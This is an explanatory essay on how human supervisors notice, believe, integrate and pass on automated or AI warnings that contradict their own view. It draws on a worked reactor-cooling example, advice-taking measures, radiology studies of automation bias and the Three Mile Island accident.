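# Do human supervisors act on AI warnings that contradict their own view?

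## How a warning reaches a supervisor's decision

In supervisory control, a machine does the routine work while a person watches it and can stop or correct it. Refineries, airliners and intensive care wards have run this way for decades, and companies now run groups of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in much the same way. The supervisor receives warnings, which are automated messages that something may be wrong. Many are easy to deal with because they match what the supervisor already suspects. Warnings are harder to deal with when they contradict the supervisor's view of what is happening, why it is happening and what will happen next. The supervisor can then make either of two errors, dismissing a correct warning or obeying a mistaken one, and measures that reduce one error can easily increase the other.

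### What automation leaves to people

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". During normal operation, the operator makes occasional fine adjustments and otherwise waits. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants, explained why this job is harder than it looks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the rare and unfamiliar events that nobody could specify in advance.

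The operator is poorly prepared for those events. People recall knowledge well when they use it often, and someone who only monitors a plant seldom uses what they know about it. Operators also need time to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who monitors the plant and has to step in quickly doesn't have that time, and so decides on minimal information.

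Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, and somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Bainbridge argued that a person cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer can take more factors into account, and faster. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An operator who disagrees cannot trace the computer's steps to find where they disagree, unless the designers made it decide by methods, and at a pace, that a person can follow. And if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the human should overrule it. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She relied on other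 people's studies and plants she knew, and did no experiment of her own, but this part of her argument depends little on the technology of 1983.

### One warning, six steps

Suppose Ines supervises two chemical reactors on a night shift. The reaction in reactor 2 gives off heat, and river water running through a jacket around the vessel carries it away. A controller keeps the temperature steady by adjusting the water valve. Tonight the valve is 90 per cent open instead of the usual 60. Ines has noticed this and thinks the controller is letting more water through because hot weather has warmed the river, and warm water cools less well.

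At 3.10 a message appears: "R2 cooling: valve deviation, possible blockage." The software has compared the valve position with earlier batches and nothing else. As it happens, weed from the river is clogging the strainer, a filter in the water line. The temperature is still perfect, because the controller keeps opening the valve to make up for the blockage. Once the valve is fully open there is no more cooling to be had, and the temperature will climb. (Bainbridge described this pattern too: automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.)

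For the message to do its job, Ines has to get through six steps.

1. **Notice it.** She is busy starting up reactor 1, and the message is one line among a dozen.
2. **Understand it.** She has to know that "valve deviation" means the valve is further open than in earlier batches, and that a blockage could leave the reactor without enough cooling.
3. **Believe it.** The same message came up twice this week, and both times the cause was the warm river.
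4. **Fit it into her picture.** She has two explanations for one open valve and has to find out which is true. The flow meter can settle it. If the river is warm, more water than usual is passing through. If the strainer is clogging, the flow is no higher than usual even though the valve is nearly wide open.
5. **Act on it.** She slows the feed of the chemical that produces the heat and sends a technician to switch the water to the spare strainer.
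6. **Pass it on.** The technician needs to know what he is looking for, and the day shift needs to hear about the weed before it clogs the spare as well.

People do not always take the steps in this order, and in particular they tend to mix belief with fit. The list still helps locate a failure, which matters because a louder tone does nothing for a supervisor who heard the message but did not believe it.

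### Noticing and understanding

The standard terms for what an operator needs to know at a given moment come from Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Situation awareness has three levels, which Lou, Lu and colleagues restate in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) as perceiving the cues that matter to the task, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

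Ines is fine on the first level, since she knows that the valve is at 90 per cent and that the temperature is steady. Her comprehension is wrong, so her projection is wrong too. She expects the valve to close again when the night gets cooler, but it is heading for its stop. A bigger display of the valve position would not help her, because she already has the number. The message offers some help with comprehension ("possible blockage") but none with projection. She needs an estimate of how long the cooling will last to judge whether the flow meter can wait until reactor 1 is running.

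Endsley identifies attention and working memory as the critical limits on what operators can take in and interpret. Every message uses some of this limited capacity, even if it turns out to be harmless. Bainbridge thought alarms were essential in a plant with many control loops, but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse the operator.

### Believing the warning and fitting it in

Two false alarms in a week give Ines a fair reason to doubt the source of the message, and she may dismiss it without considering its content. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), drawing on older research on automation, write in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that operators commonly resolve a conflict with a machine by ignoring it and relying on their own judgement. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process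 to manual. Ignoring the machine takes little effort and does no harm where the person is the better judge. Where the machine is better, the supervisor loses its advice and, as Matthews and colleagues point out, the chance to learn how to work with it.

If Ines does consider the content, she has to reconcile it with what she already thinks. The data/frame account of sensemaking, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed partly in research for the US Army, describes how people do this. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is the story a person uses to explain what they see. One or two early pieces of data anchor the frame, which then shapes which later data seem relevant and how the person interprets them. So when Ines weighs the message, she already sees the open valve as evidence of a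 warm river rather than as a neutral fact.

When new data conflict with the frame, three responses matter most for warnings. (The full model has six activities, including elaborating a frame, comparing several and searching for one.)

- She can keep the frame by explaining the data away: the software always does this in hot weather.
- She can question the frame: if the river is to blame, the flow ought to be up, so is it?
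- She can replace the frame. The flow turns out to be ordinary, the strainer becomes the new story, and she remembers that someone mentioned weed at the water intake on Sunday. Sieck and colleagues list the recovery of discarded data as part of re-framing.

Supervisors are often right to explain a warning away. Frames exist partly to filter out noise, and many oddities in a control room have ordinary causes. But a harmless explanation is nearly always available and easy to think of, and until somebody checks, a wrong dismissal feels the same to the supervisor as a right one.

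One of the Army experiments shows that people can notice an anomaly and agree that it is important without questioning the assumptions behind it. The researchers gave participants, from laypeople to experts, a written account of a real problem in Kosovo. US forces had withdrawn the armoured vehicles that escorted a bus full of Serb students, and the number of riders had fallen from between 60 and 80 a day to 10. Nearly three quarters of the participants identified the drop as the central problem, regardless of experience. Far fewer asked why the students had stopped riding: 10 per cent of the laypeople, 4 per cent of the trained novices, 23 per cent of the officers with field experience and half of the experts. Outside the expert group, a similarly low share asked whether someone other than the students was making the decision. The students' mothers were making it, but only three participants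 thought of the family, and experience made no difference to that. The groups were small and nobody faced an alarm or time pressure, so the percentages will not transfer to a control room.

A person's goal at that moment seems to affect how they respond to contradictory evidence. Sieck and colleagues built on a 1993 laboratory study in which Dunbar gave participants a wrong hypothesis about how genes control other genes. Participants who kept looking for support for it never found the real mechanism, while those who set out to explain the odd results tended to find it. When Dunbar later observed working biologists, some very experienced ones made the opposite mistake and threw out good data that confirmed their hypothesis. A supervisor who abandons a sound view of the situation whenever an AI warning contradicts it makes a comparable mistake.

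### Acting on the warning

A supervisor integrates a warning by completing the fourth step, which means either revising the picture or rejecting the warning for a reason they have checked. For example, if Ines looks at the flow meter, finds the flow well above normal and concludes that the river really is warm, she has integrated the warning, even though she rejected it and the batch continues as before.

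Acting on a warning is weak evidence that it changed the supervisor's view. Suppose the plant's rules require her to slow the feed at every cooling warning. She slows it but still believes the river is warm, and at 3.30, with the temperature still perfect, she turns the feed back up.

The possible outcomes make a two-by-two table.

| | The warning is right: weed is clogging the strainer | The warning is wrong: the river is merely warm |
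|---|---|---|
| **Ines follows it** | She slows the feed and saves the batch | She slows a healthy batch and sends the technician out for nothing |
| **Ines dismisses it** | The valve reaches its stop and the reactor overheats | The batch finishes on time |

The table shows the results but not how Ines reached them. In the bottom right cell, she may have read the flow meter, or she may have silenced the message without reading it. If she makes a habit of silencing messages unread, she will eventually end up in the bottom left cell. Integration doesn't guarantee a correct decision either, since a faulty flow meter could lead her to reject a correct warning even though she checked the meter. To find out whether warnings change decisions, we need to know what the supervisor believed before and after the warning, as well as what she did.

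Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when the system warns, from reliance, which is taking no precaution when it doesn't. The two don't always go together. Ines might ignore half the messages she gets and still never look at the flow meter unless a message prompts her. Researchers who study AI advice use "reliance" to mean following the advice, which is closer to what alarm researchers call compliance.

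Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. It produces errors of commission, as when Ines slows a healthy batch because of a message she didn't check, and errors of omission, as when she misses a clogged strainer because no message came. The table has no cell for errors of omission because they involve no warning to follow or dismiss, so an audit of responses to warnings alone will miss them.

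Telling supervisors to check everything does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

### Passing the warning on

By 3.20 only Ines knows about the weed. She and the technician need shared understanding, which is the part of the situation that the people and systems working together understand in compatible enough ways to act on.

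Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term common ground for the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people need in order to do anything together. "Mutual" means that both people must know about the strainer and each must be able to count on the other knowing. Clark and Brennan say that people who act together have to update this common ground moment by moment. According to a later paper, *Grounding in Multi-modal Task-Oriented Collaboration*, they succeed when they mutually believe that they have understood what the speaker meant well enough for the current purpose. Their evidence for that belief varies in strength, and may be a display of what one has understood, an acknowledgement, a move to the next expected step or just continued attention. If the technician answers "weed in the strainer on 2, I'll switch to the spare and read you the flow", Ines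 knows what he took from her message. She would learn little from "OK", which is all that operators convey when they press the button to acknowledge an alarm.

People establish common ground through conversation, and shared mental models are the more lasting knowledge that a team brings to it. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper by Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), summarises the idea that team members coordinate better when they hold compatible understandings of the task (goals, procedures, equipment) and of the team (who does what, who knows what). They don't all need to know the same things. The technician doesn't need to know the chemistry of reactor 2, but he and Ines must agree on what a blocked strainer would do to the reactor and on who may slow the feed. Teams develop these models through training, briefings and time working together, according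 to Lou and colleagues, and the models let people anticipate what a colleague needs to hear.

A shared log or dashboard would not do the same job, because it holds only the data and each reader has to interpret it. The day shift can see every reading Ines had: the valve at 90 per cent, the temperature steady and the outside air hot. For most of her night, those readings supported the wrong explanation, and a reader who starts with that explanation will find it confirmed.

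Lindley and colleagues saw something similar in office work with AI agents. A scientific team kept its notes, definitions and specifications in a common repository, but people did not necessarily check it for updates, and when an agent asked the team one question, three members gave three different answers. In a machine-learning research team, people believed they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities differently, and they often didn't notice the difference until the next meeting. These are small qualitative studies, with four and seven participants, and the researchers have not yet tested the framework they based on them. The studies do show how people's understanding can diverge even when they have the same files and don't openly disagree.

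AI agents add two difficulties of their own. First, a fluent warning may give no sign of whether the agent and the supervisor mean the same thing by it. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and others in which language models produced fewer of the small checks and acknowledgements that people use to establish understanding, and appeared to respond as if common ground already existed. Second, agents can change between episodes through a model update, new tools or accumulated memory, as Lou and colleagues write in a commentary without data of its own. A supervisor may have learned over several months which of an agent's warnings to take seriously, but that knowledge may no longer apply after an update.

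## Measuring whether conflicting warnings change decisions

Suppose supervisors at Ines's plant act on 868 of the 1,000 warnings they receive in a year. In 800 of the 1,000 cases, the supervisor already suspected trouble and would have acted anyway. In the other 200, the supervisor thought all was well and acted on only 68 of the warnings, or 34 per cent. The plant's managers would see only the high overall rate, which makes the warnings look effective, because their records show what supervisors did but not what they believed before each warning.

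### Recording the first judgement

Separating the 800 from the 200 requires recording the supervisor's judgement before the warning appears. Psychologists who study advice have a standard procedure for this, the judge-advisor system, in which a person decides, receives advice and then decides again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues adapted it to AI in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). On a question with two possible answers, the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations.

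Schemmer and colleagues discard the four combinations in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If the person's final answer is the same, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If it is different, they have chosen something that neither proposed, which is hardly reliance on either. In the four remaining combinations, a person who was wrong accepts or rejects correct advice, or a person who was right accepts or rejects wrong advice.

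Asking Ines afterwards what she had thought is a poor substitute for asking her beforehand, because once she knows about the weed in the strainer, she may well remember doubting that valve all along.

Most researchers now follow the two-step procedure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used the procedure. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so the method is better established than any finding about professionals.

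The procedure has a side effect, because a person who has just committed to an answer may defend it. Yaniv et al. (2012) argue that people with a prior opinion give other people's opinions less weight than their own, so they benefit less from them than they could. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel propose that people suspend their own judgement. They asked participants to estimate the calories in foods using other people's opinions, and prevented one group from forming its own estimate first. Asking for a written first judgement could therefore make supervisors look more stubborn than they are at work. Researchers could check this by asking only half of the participants for a first judgement and comparing the final decisions of the two halves.

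On a live site, the routine log can record the supervisor's first judgement, so nobody has to hold back a real warning while they fill in a form. If Ines writes "R2 valve 90, river warm, no action" at 3.00, that entry is her first judgement for the warning at 3.10.

### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the gap:

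weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say Ines puts the risk of a blockage at 10 per cent, the system estimates 70 per cent, and she then settles on 25 per cent. She has moved 15 of the 60 points towards the system's estimate, so the weight is 15/60 = 0.25. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice, 1 if she adopts it, above 1 if she overshoots it, and below 0 if she moves away from it. The formula divides by zero when the advice equals her first estimate, and the result mostly reflects rounding when the two are very close. This is one more reason to look only at real disagreements.

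The measure is easy to misread because the same average can describe teams that a manager would want to treat very differently. If a team averages 0.25, everyone may have moved a quarter of the way toward the system's figure, or one person in four may have adopted it outright while the rest ignored it.

We also can't tell from the weight alone whether the decision changed. If Ines slows the feed only when she estimates the risk at 30 per cent or more, she won't slow it after moving from 10 to 25. Had she moved from 28 to 31, she would have slowed it, even though the weight would have been only 0.07.

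In the psychologist Ilan Yaniv's classic experiments, reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), people gave an opinion, received advice and then gave a final judgement. Yaniv inferred from these how much weight they had put on their own opinion and on the advice. They gave more weight to their own opinion, and the more they knew about the subject, the more they discounted the advice. They also gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion. Using the advice made their judgements significantly more accurate, though not by as much as it could have.

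The finding about distance is awkward for anyone who designs warnings. The message that contradicts the supervisor most is the one that could correct the biggest mistake, and on this evidence it gets the smallest weight. (It may still get the biggest movement. A weight of 0.25 across a gap of 60 points is a move of 15 points, while a weight of 0.5 across a gap of 10 is a move of 5.)

However, a rational person can also discount advice that is far from their own opinion, as Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010) show mathematically in *Why do people give less weight to advice*. Their argument assumes that people know their own competence better than the advisor's. A very different opinion is then evidence about the advisor as well as about the question. If a new sensor reported that the river was at 60 degrees, Ines would be right to doubt the sensor.

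Schultze et al. (2015) concluded from their experiments that the use of advice depends on its distance from a person's own estimate in a more complex way than earlier researchers had assumed, rather than simply falling as the distance grows. I would not build a correction for distance into a warning system based on these studies. They also concern advice about estimates, given without alarms or time pressure.

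### Switching rates

Weight of advice needs no knowledge of who was right, which makes it convenient and also limits its use. Someone who moves halfway towards everything gets the same score for good advice as for bad. For yes/no decisions, Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates that keep the two apart:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
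- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps their answer, out of all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect supervisor would score 1 on each. Here are the 200 conflicting warnings from the plant, now showing whether each one was correct.

| | Supervisor switches | Supervisor holds firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
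| **AI right** | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| **AI wrong** | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Relative AI reliance is 48/120, or 40 per cent. Relative self-reliance is 60/80, or 75 per cent. The supervisors are right in 48 + 60 = 108 of the 200 cases, or 54 per cent. Always following the AI would have made them right in 120 cases (60 per cent), and never following it in 80 (40 per cent). So the AI improves on the supervisors' own judgement, but they lose some of the improvement by overruling it.

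The supervisors' judgement did add something. They switched to the AI's view in 40 per cent of the cases where it was right and 25 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they could tell the two apart to some degree. If they had switched just as often but at random, they would have been right in only 47 per cent of cases. Their main problem was that they switched too rarely. To beat a rule of always following the AI, they would have had to accept more than 60 of the 120 correct warnings while still rejecting wrong ones as often as they did.

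Even 200 disagreements are a small sample. By chance alone, each of the two rates could be off by nine or ten points in either direction, and the 54 per cent figure by six or seven, so the plant could not quite rule out that its supervisors do as well as the rule. Collecting those disagreements took a year and 1,000 warnings, which is a good reason to also test people in a simulator, where the designer can make disagreements as common as necessary.

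Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 199 people from an online recruitment site, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict on each and could then change their answer. The AI was normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on half. In the group that saw only the verdicts, people switched to correct advice in 30 per cent of cases and kept their own answer despite wrong advice in 72 per cent.

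This group seems to have kept its answers most of the time, whether or not the AI was right. People switched in 30 per cent of cases when the advice was correct and in 28 per cent when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues read the 72 per cent of cases in which people rejected wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. I don't think it is, because the two switching rates are practically the same. The group's accuracy was 55.5 per cent before the advice and 53.9 per cent after it.

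This is why researchers need to report both rates. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the first rate and lowered the second, so a researcher who reported only one could have called the same explanations a success or a failure. The rates also differ between tasks. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong AI advice in only 38 to 40 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent in the hotel experiment.

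Both rates depend on somebody knowing who was right. The designer of a simulator knows this, but in a plant the evidence can disappear when the supervisor acts. If Ines slows the feed in time, the reactor never overheats, and nothing proves that it would have. Somebody has to open the strainer and look, including after some of the warnings that supervisors dismissed. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can also be partly correct. A warning of "blockage in the pump" would have been right about the danger but wrong about the place, so it makes sense to score the hazard and the cause separately.

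### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The best evidence on professionals comes from medical imaging, because researchers can show many doctors the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists old chest X-rays from Stanford's healthcare system and asked how probable various abnormalities were. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Since most chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five specialists.

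Committing to a first answer might distort the result, so the researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists never saw the same patient twice, and the researchers compared results across conditions. In another, 33 radiologists assessed every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 assessed fifty patients first without the AI and then with it. The order of the readings had no detectable effect on diagnostic quality, so committing to a first answer does not seem to have distorted the result here.

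The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the AI with a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86 per cent. The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, reducing the average gap between doctor and AI by about 18 per cent, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4 per cent.

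The average effect of zero combines gains and losses. The predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI gave an abnormality a low probability, and worsened it when the AI gave an intermediate one. They helped radiologists who had been uncertain and hurt the performance of those who had been confident that there was no abnormality. More information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions incorrectly.

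To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which the radiologist's final opinion is a weighted sum of two pieces of evidence:

final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. Using the logarithm of the odds lets us add independent pieces of evidence. An ideal reader would give the AI's evidence and their own reading a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1), counting the AI's evidence only as far as it goes beyond what they already knew. In the best-fitting model, the weight was 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

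In the same model, the radiologists made a second mistake by treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. Underweighting the prediction could not explain the harm on its own, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up better off than without the advice. But counting the same evidence twice can move a person too far, or in the wrong direction.

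The researchers registered the experiment in advance but not this modelling, and CheXpert dates from 2019. Still, the AI outperformed most of the doctors but did not improve their performance on average. General distrust is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors had read about the AI's performance and seen fifty examples of its output before they began, and only 16 per cent of those who answered a survey at the end thought it was inaccurate.

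### Mammogram readers who gave it too much

A well-controlled experiment on breast imaging suggests the opposite. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

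| Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers did best, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI did. There were only five of them, compared with eleven readers in each of the other groups, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

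The researchers did not compare these readings with readings without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. We don't know how many of the twelve mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves, so we can't calculate how many of their errors the AI caused.

*Automation bias in action*, a 2026 British study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions and scored each one. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports the results in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. With the AI, the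 readers also looked at these images slightly less closely, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

The AI helped readers, however, on healthy breasts that it had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 21 per cent of these unaided and 39 per cent with the AI, which suggests that they weren't simply obeying it. A low score from the AI may have reassured them about a spot they would otherwise have worried about. On one normal mammogram, the tool showed three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who marked something fell from six to two. Some of the gain might also come from practice, because readers always did the unaided round first, but practice can't explain why they missed more cancers.

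The harm in Taib's study came from errors of omission, in which readers saw no AI mark on a cancer and missed it. In Dratsch's experiment the AI always offered a rating, so a wrong one could lead to an error of commission. The two switching rates for a warning channel should therefore include cases in which the system gave no warning but the supervisor had reason for concern. If Ines suspects a blockage and the software gives no warning, that should also count as a disagreement.

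Other recent results make the size of the effect less certain. Radiologists in a study from Milan followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), however, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI than without. With AI, they also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Technology Networks reports that the study included twelve radiologists and 150 cases, half of them with cancer.

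I suspect that the benefit and the harm both arise because readers look where the AI points. This saves effort when it points at the cancer, but leads them to miss the cancer when it doesn't, so the balance depends on how often the AI misses something. Experiments like these deliberately include more misses than occur in practice. In the British study, the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. The fall from 71 to 39 per cent therefore describes what happens when the AI misses a cancer, not the overall loss in a screening programme.

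### How people can underweight and overweight the same system

The two errors are compatible. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on a patient's X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30 per cent. How much should she change her estimate?

If the AI has found something independent of the shadow, its 30 per cent is new support, because it is well above the usual 10, and combining the two pieces of evidence gives 49 per cent. If the AI is only responding to the same shadow, it adds nothing and she should stay at 20. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she goes to about 30 per cent in both situations, which is too low if the AI's evidence is independent and too high if it isn't.

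The example also shows that two measures of the AI's influence can give very different results. She moved from 20 to 30 when the advice was 30, so her weight of advice is close to 1, as if she had simply adopted the AI's answer. But the weight on the AI's evidence in the model is 0.26. Anyone comparing studies of "underweighting" has to check which of the two the researchers calculated.

People can also make both errors in different cases. The hotel participants rejected 70 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them and accepted 28 per cent of the wrong advice. Telling them to trust the AI more would have reduced the first error but increased the second, so they needed a better way to tell good advice from bad.

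The studies also differed in when and how people received advice. Yaniv's and Schemmer's participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, while the mammogram readers saw the AI's output along with the image and may never have formed their own view. Timing can't fully explain the difference in results, because most of Agarwal's radiologists also saw the prediction together with the X-ray and still underweighted it. Dratsch's AI was right ten times in a row before its first mistake, and it gave a finished rating, whereas CheXpert gave a probability. No single experiment has varied all of these factors, so it is hard to say which matters most.

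Skill seems to affect how well people use an AI's advice, though somewhat unpredictably. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied volunteers who watch video clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing. The volunteers worked first alone and then with a simulated AI. Novices improved with the AI but didn't reach its level. Highly proficient volunteers could generally tell when to follow it. Results varied most among volunteers who were about as good as the AI, with its advice helping some and hurting others.

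That fits with Dratsch's finding that experienced readers resisted wrong ratings better, but it fits less well with later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite. In those analyses, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more. A company that wants to know whether its senior supervisors handle warnings well will therefore have to measure how they respond to them, and it could usefully ask the supervisors how often they expect to be right.

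### Asking the supervisor what is happening

All of these measures compare answers or actions, so they don't show whether the supervisor's understanding of the situation changed. Situation-awareness probes test that directly. In the best-known version, which Endsley developed, the experimenter pauses a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions covering Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's record.

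Here is how Ines might answer before the warning, and in two versions of what follows.

| Question | 3.05, before the warning | 3.15, she has revised her picture | 3.15, she has only complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far open is the valve? | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Why? | The river is warm | The strainer is clogging | The river is warm |
| What will it do in the next hour? | Close a little as the night cools | Reach its stop | Close a little as the night cools |
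| What have you done about it? | Nothing | Slowed the feed | Slowed the feed |

Only the middle two questions distinguish the two versions at 3.15, and they also help to predict whether she will turn the feed back up. Asking only for readings from the display would miss the difference.

The experimenter can learn more from the second question by asking for probabilities. Suppose Ines first gives the warm river 85 per cent, a blockage 10 and anything else 5, then changes these to 60, 35 and 5 after the warning. If the system put a blockage at 70 per cent, she has moved 25 of the 60 points towards its estimate, a weight of advice of about 0.42. She has taken the warning seriously but still thinks the river is the most likely explanation.

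Some of the trials should use a false warning, where a good supervisor checks the warning and keeps her original view. To recognise this, the experimenter also needs to ask "What did you check?" and record which displays she opened, because she would give the same answer, "warm river", whether she had taken the warning into account or explained it away.

The chief weakness of probes is that they can produce the awareness they are meant to measure. If Ines is asked at 3.05 why the valve is open, she might check the flow meter before any warning arrives. The experimenter can hide the important question among others about reactor 1, and pause at times when nothing is wrong. A cleaner solution is to probe one group of participants just before the warning and another just after it, and compare the groups. A third, uninterrupted group shows whether the pauses affect performance. This design needs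 more participants, which is a drawback when they are licensed operators.

Blanking the screens also makes the probe a test of memory. An experienced operator may not remember the valve position because she knows exactly where to find it. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on, ask the question while the work continues and time the answer, because they expect someone who understands the situation to answer faster. But this adds to the operator's workload when she is already busy. Pausing the work, on the other hand, gives Ines a quiet minute to think about reactor 2, which she wouldn't have on a real night shift with reactor 1 starting up.

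## Finding out why a correct warning was dismissed

In a simulator, the experimenter can pause the simulation and ask Ines why she thinks the valve is open. After a real accident, investigators have to work out what people believed from recordings, instrument data and testimony. *Explaining the Patterns of Breakdown*, a chapter in Sidney Dekker's field guide to investigating human error, advises against using labels such as "complacency" or "loss of situation awareness" as explanations. If reactor 2 overheats, "Ines lost situation awareness" means little more than that she was wrong about the valve, and the designer of the warning can't tell from it what to change.

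### Reading a case step by step

A correct warning can get lost at any of the six steps from noticing it to passing it on. To find out which, take one person and one warning at a time:

1. List what the person could see at each moment. Include the reassuring readings and the other alarms, and leave out anything that investigators learned later.
2. State the picture they held, in a sentence they might have said themselves, along with the evidence that supported it.
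3. Write down the rival explanation, then look for an observation that the two explanations predict differently.
4. Mark the step at which the warning was lost.
5. Name the evidence for that. A remark on a cockpit recorder is better evidence of a belief than testimony given months later, and testimony is usually better than an investigator's guess.

In Ines's case, the third item leads to the flow meter. For the fourth, suppose she ignored the message. If the alarm log shows that she silenced it within a second, she probably didn't read it. If she wrote "river again" in her notes, she read it and explained it away.

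Other ways of dividing up the steps would also work. A team working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed research on cognition and sorted failures in nuclear control rooms into five functions: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. That list doesn't treat belief separately. For warnings, belief should be a separate step, because people often understand a message but think it is false.

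### Three Mile Island, 1979

In the second reactor at Three Mile Island (TMI) in Pennsylvania, water under high pressure carried heat away from the core. A tank of water and steam called the pressurizer, which had a relief valve on top, kept the pressure high enough to stop the water from boiling. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps elsewhere in the plant stopped, the pressure rose, the valve opened and the reactor shut itself down. All of this was normal. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the valve should have closed again, but it stuck open.

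The President's Commission on the Accident at TMI reconstructed what followed.

| Time | What the operators could see | How they took it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:01 | The light for the relief valve is off | The valve has closed | The valve is stuck open |
| 4:02 to 4:05 | Pressure falls while the water level in the pressurizer rises | Emergency pumps are adding too much water, so they cut the flow | Water is escaping through the valve |
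| From 4:06 | The level keeps rising | There is plenty of water | Steam in the reactor is pushing water into the pressurizer |
| 4:11 | An alarm signals high water in the sump of the containment building | They don't know where the water is coming from | The leak has overflowed its drain tank |
| First two hours | The drain pipe below the valve is very hot | The valve has always leaked a little, and the pipe is still cooling down | Hot coolant is flowing through the pipe |
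| After 5:00 | The coolant pumps shake violently | The pumps may break, so they switch them off | The pumps are moving steam as well as water |
| 6:22 | Pressure rises after someone closes a backup valve | | The leak has stopped |

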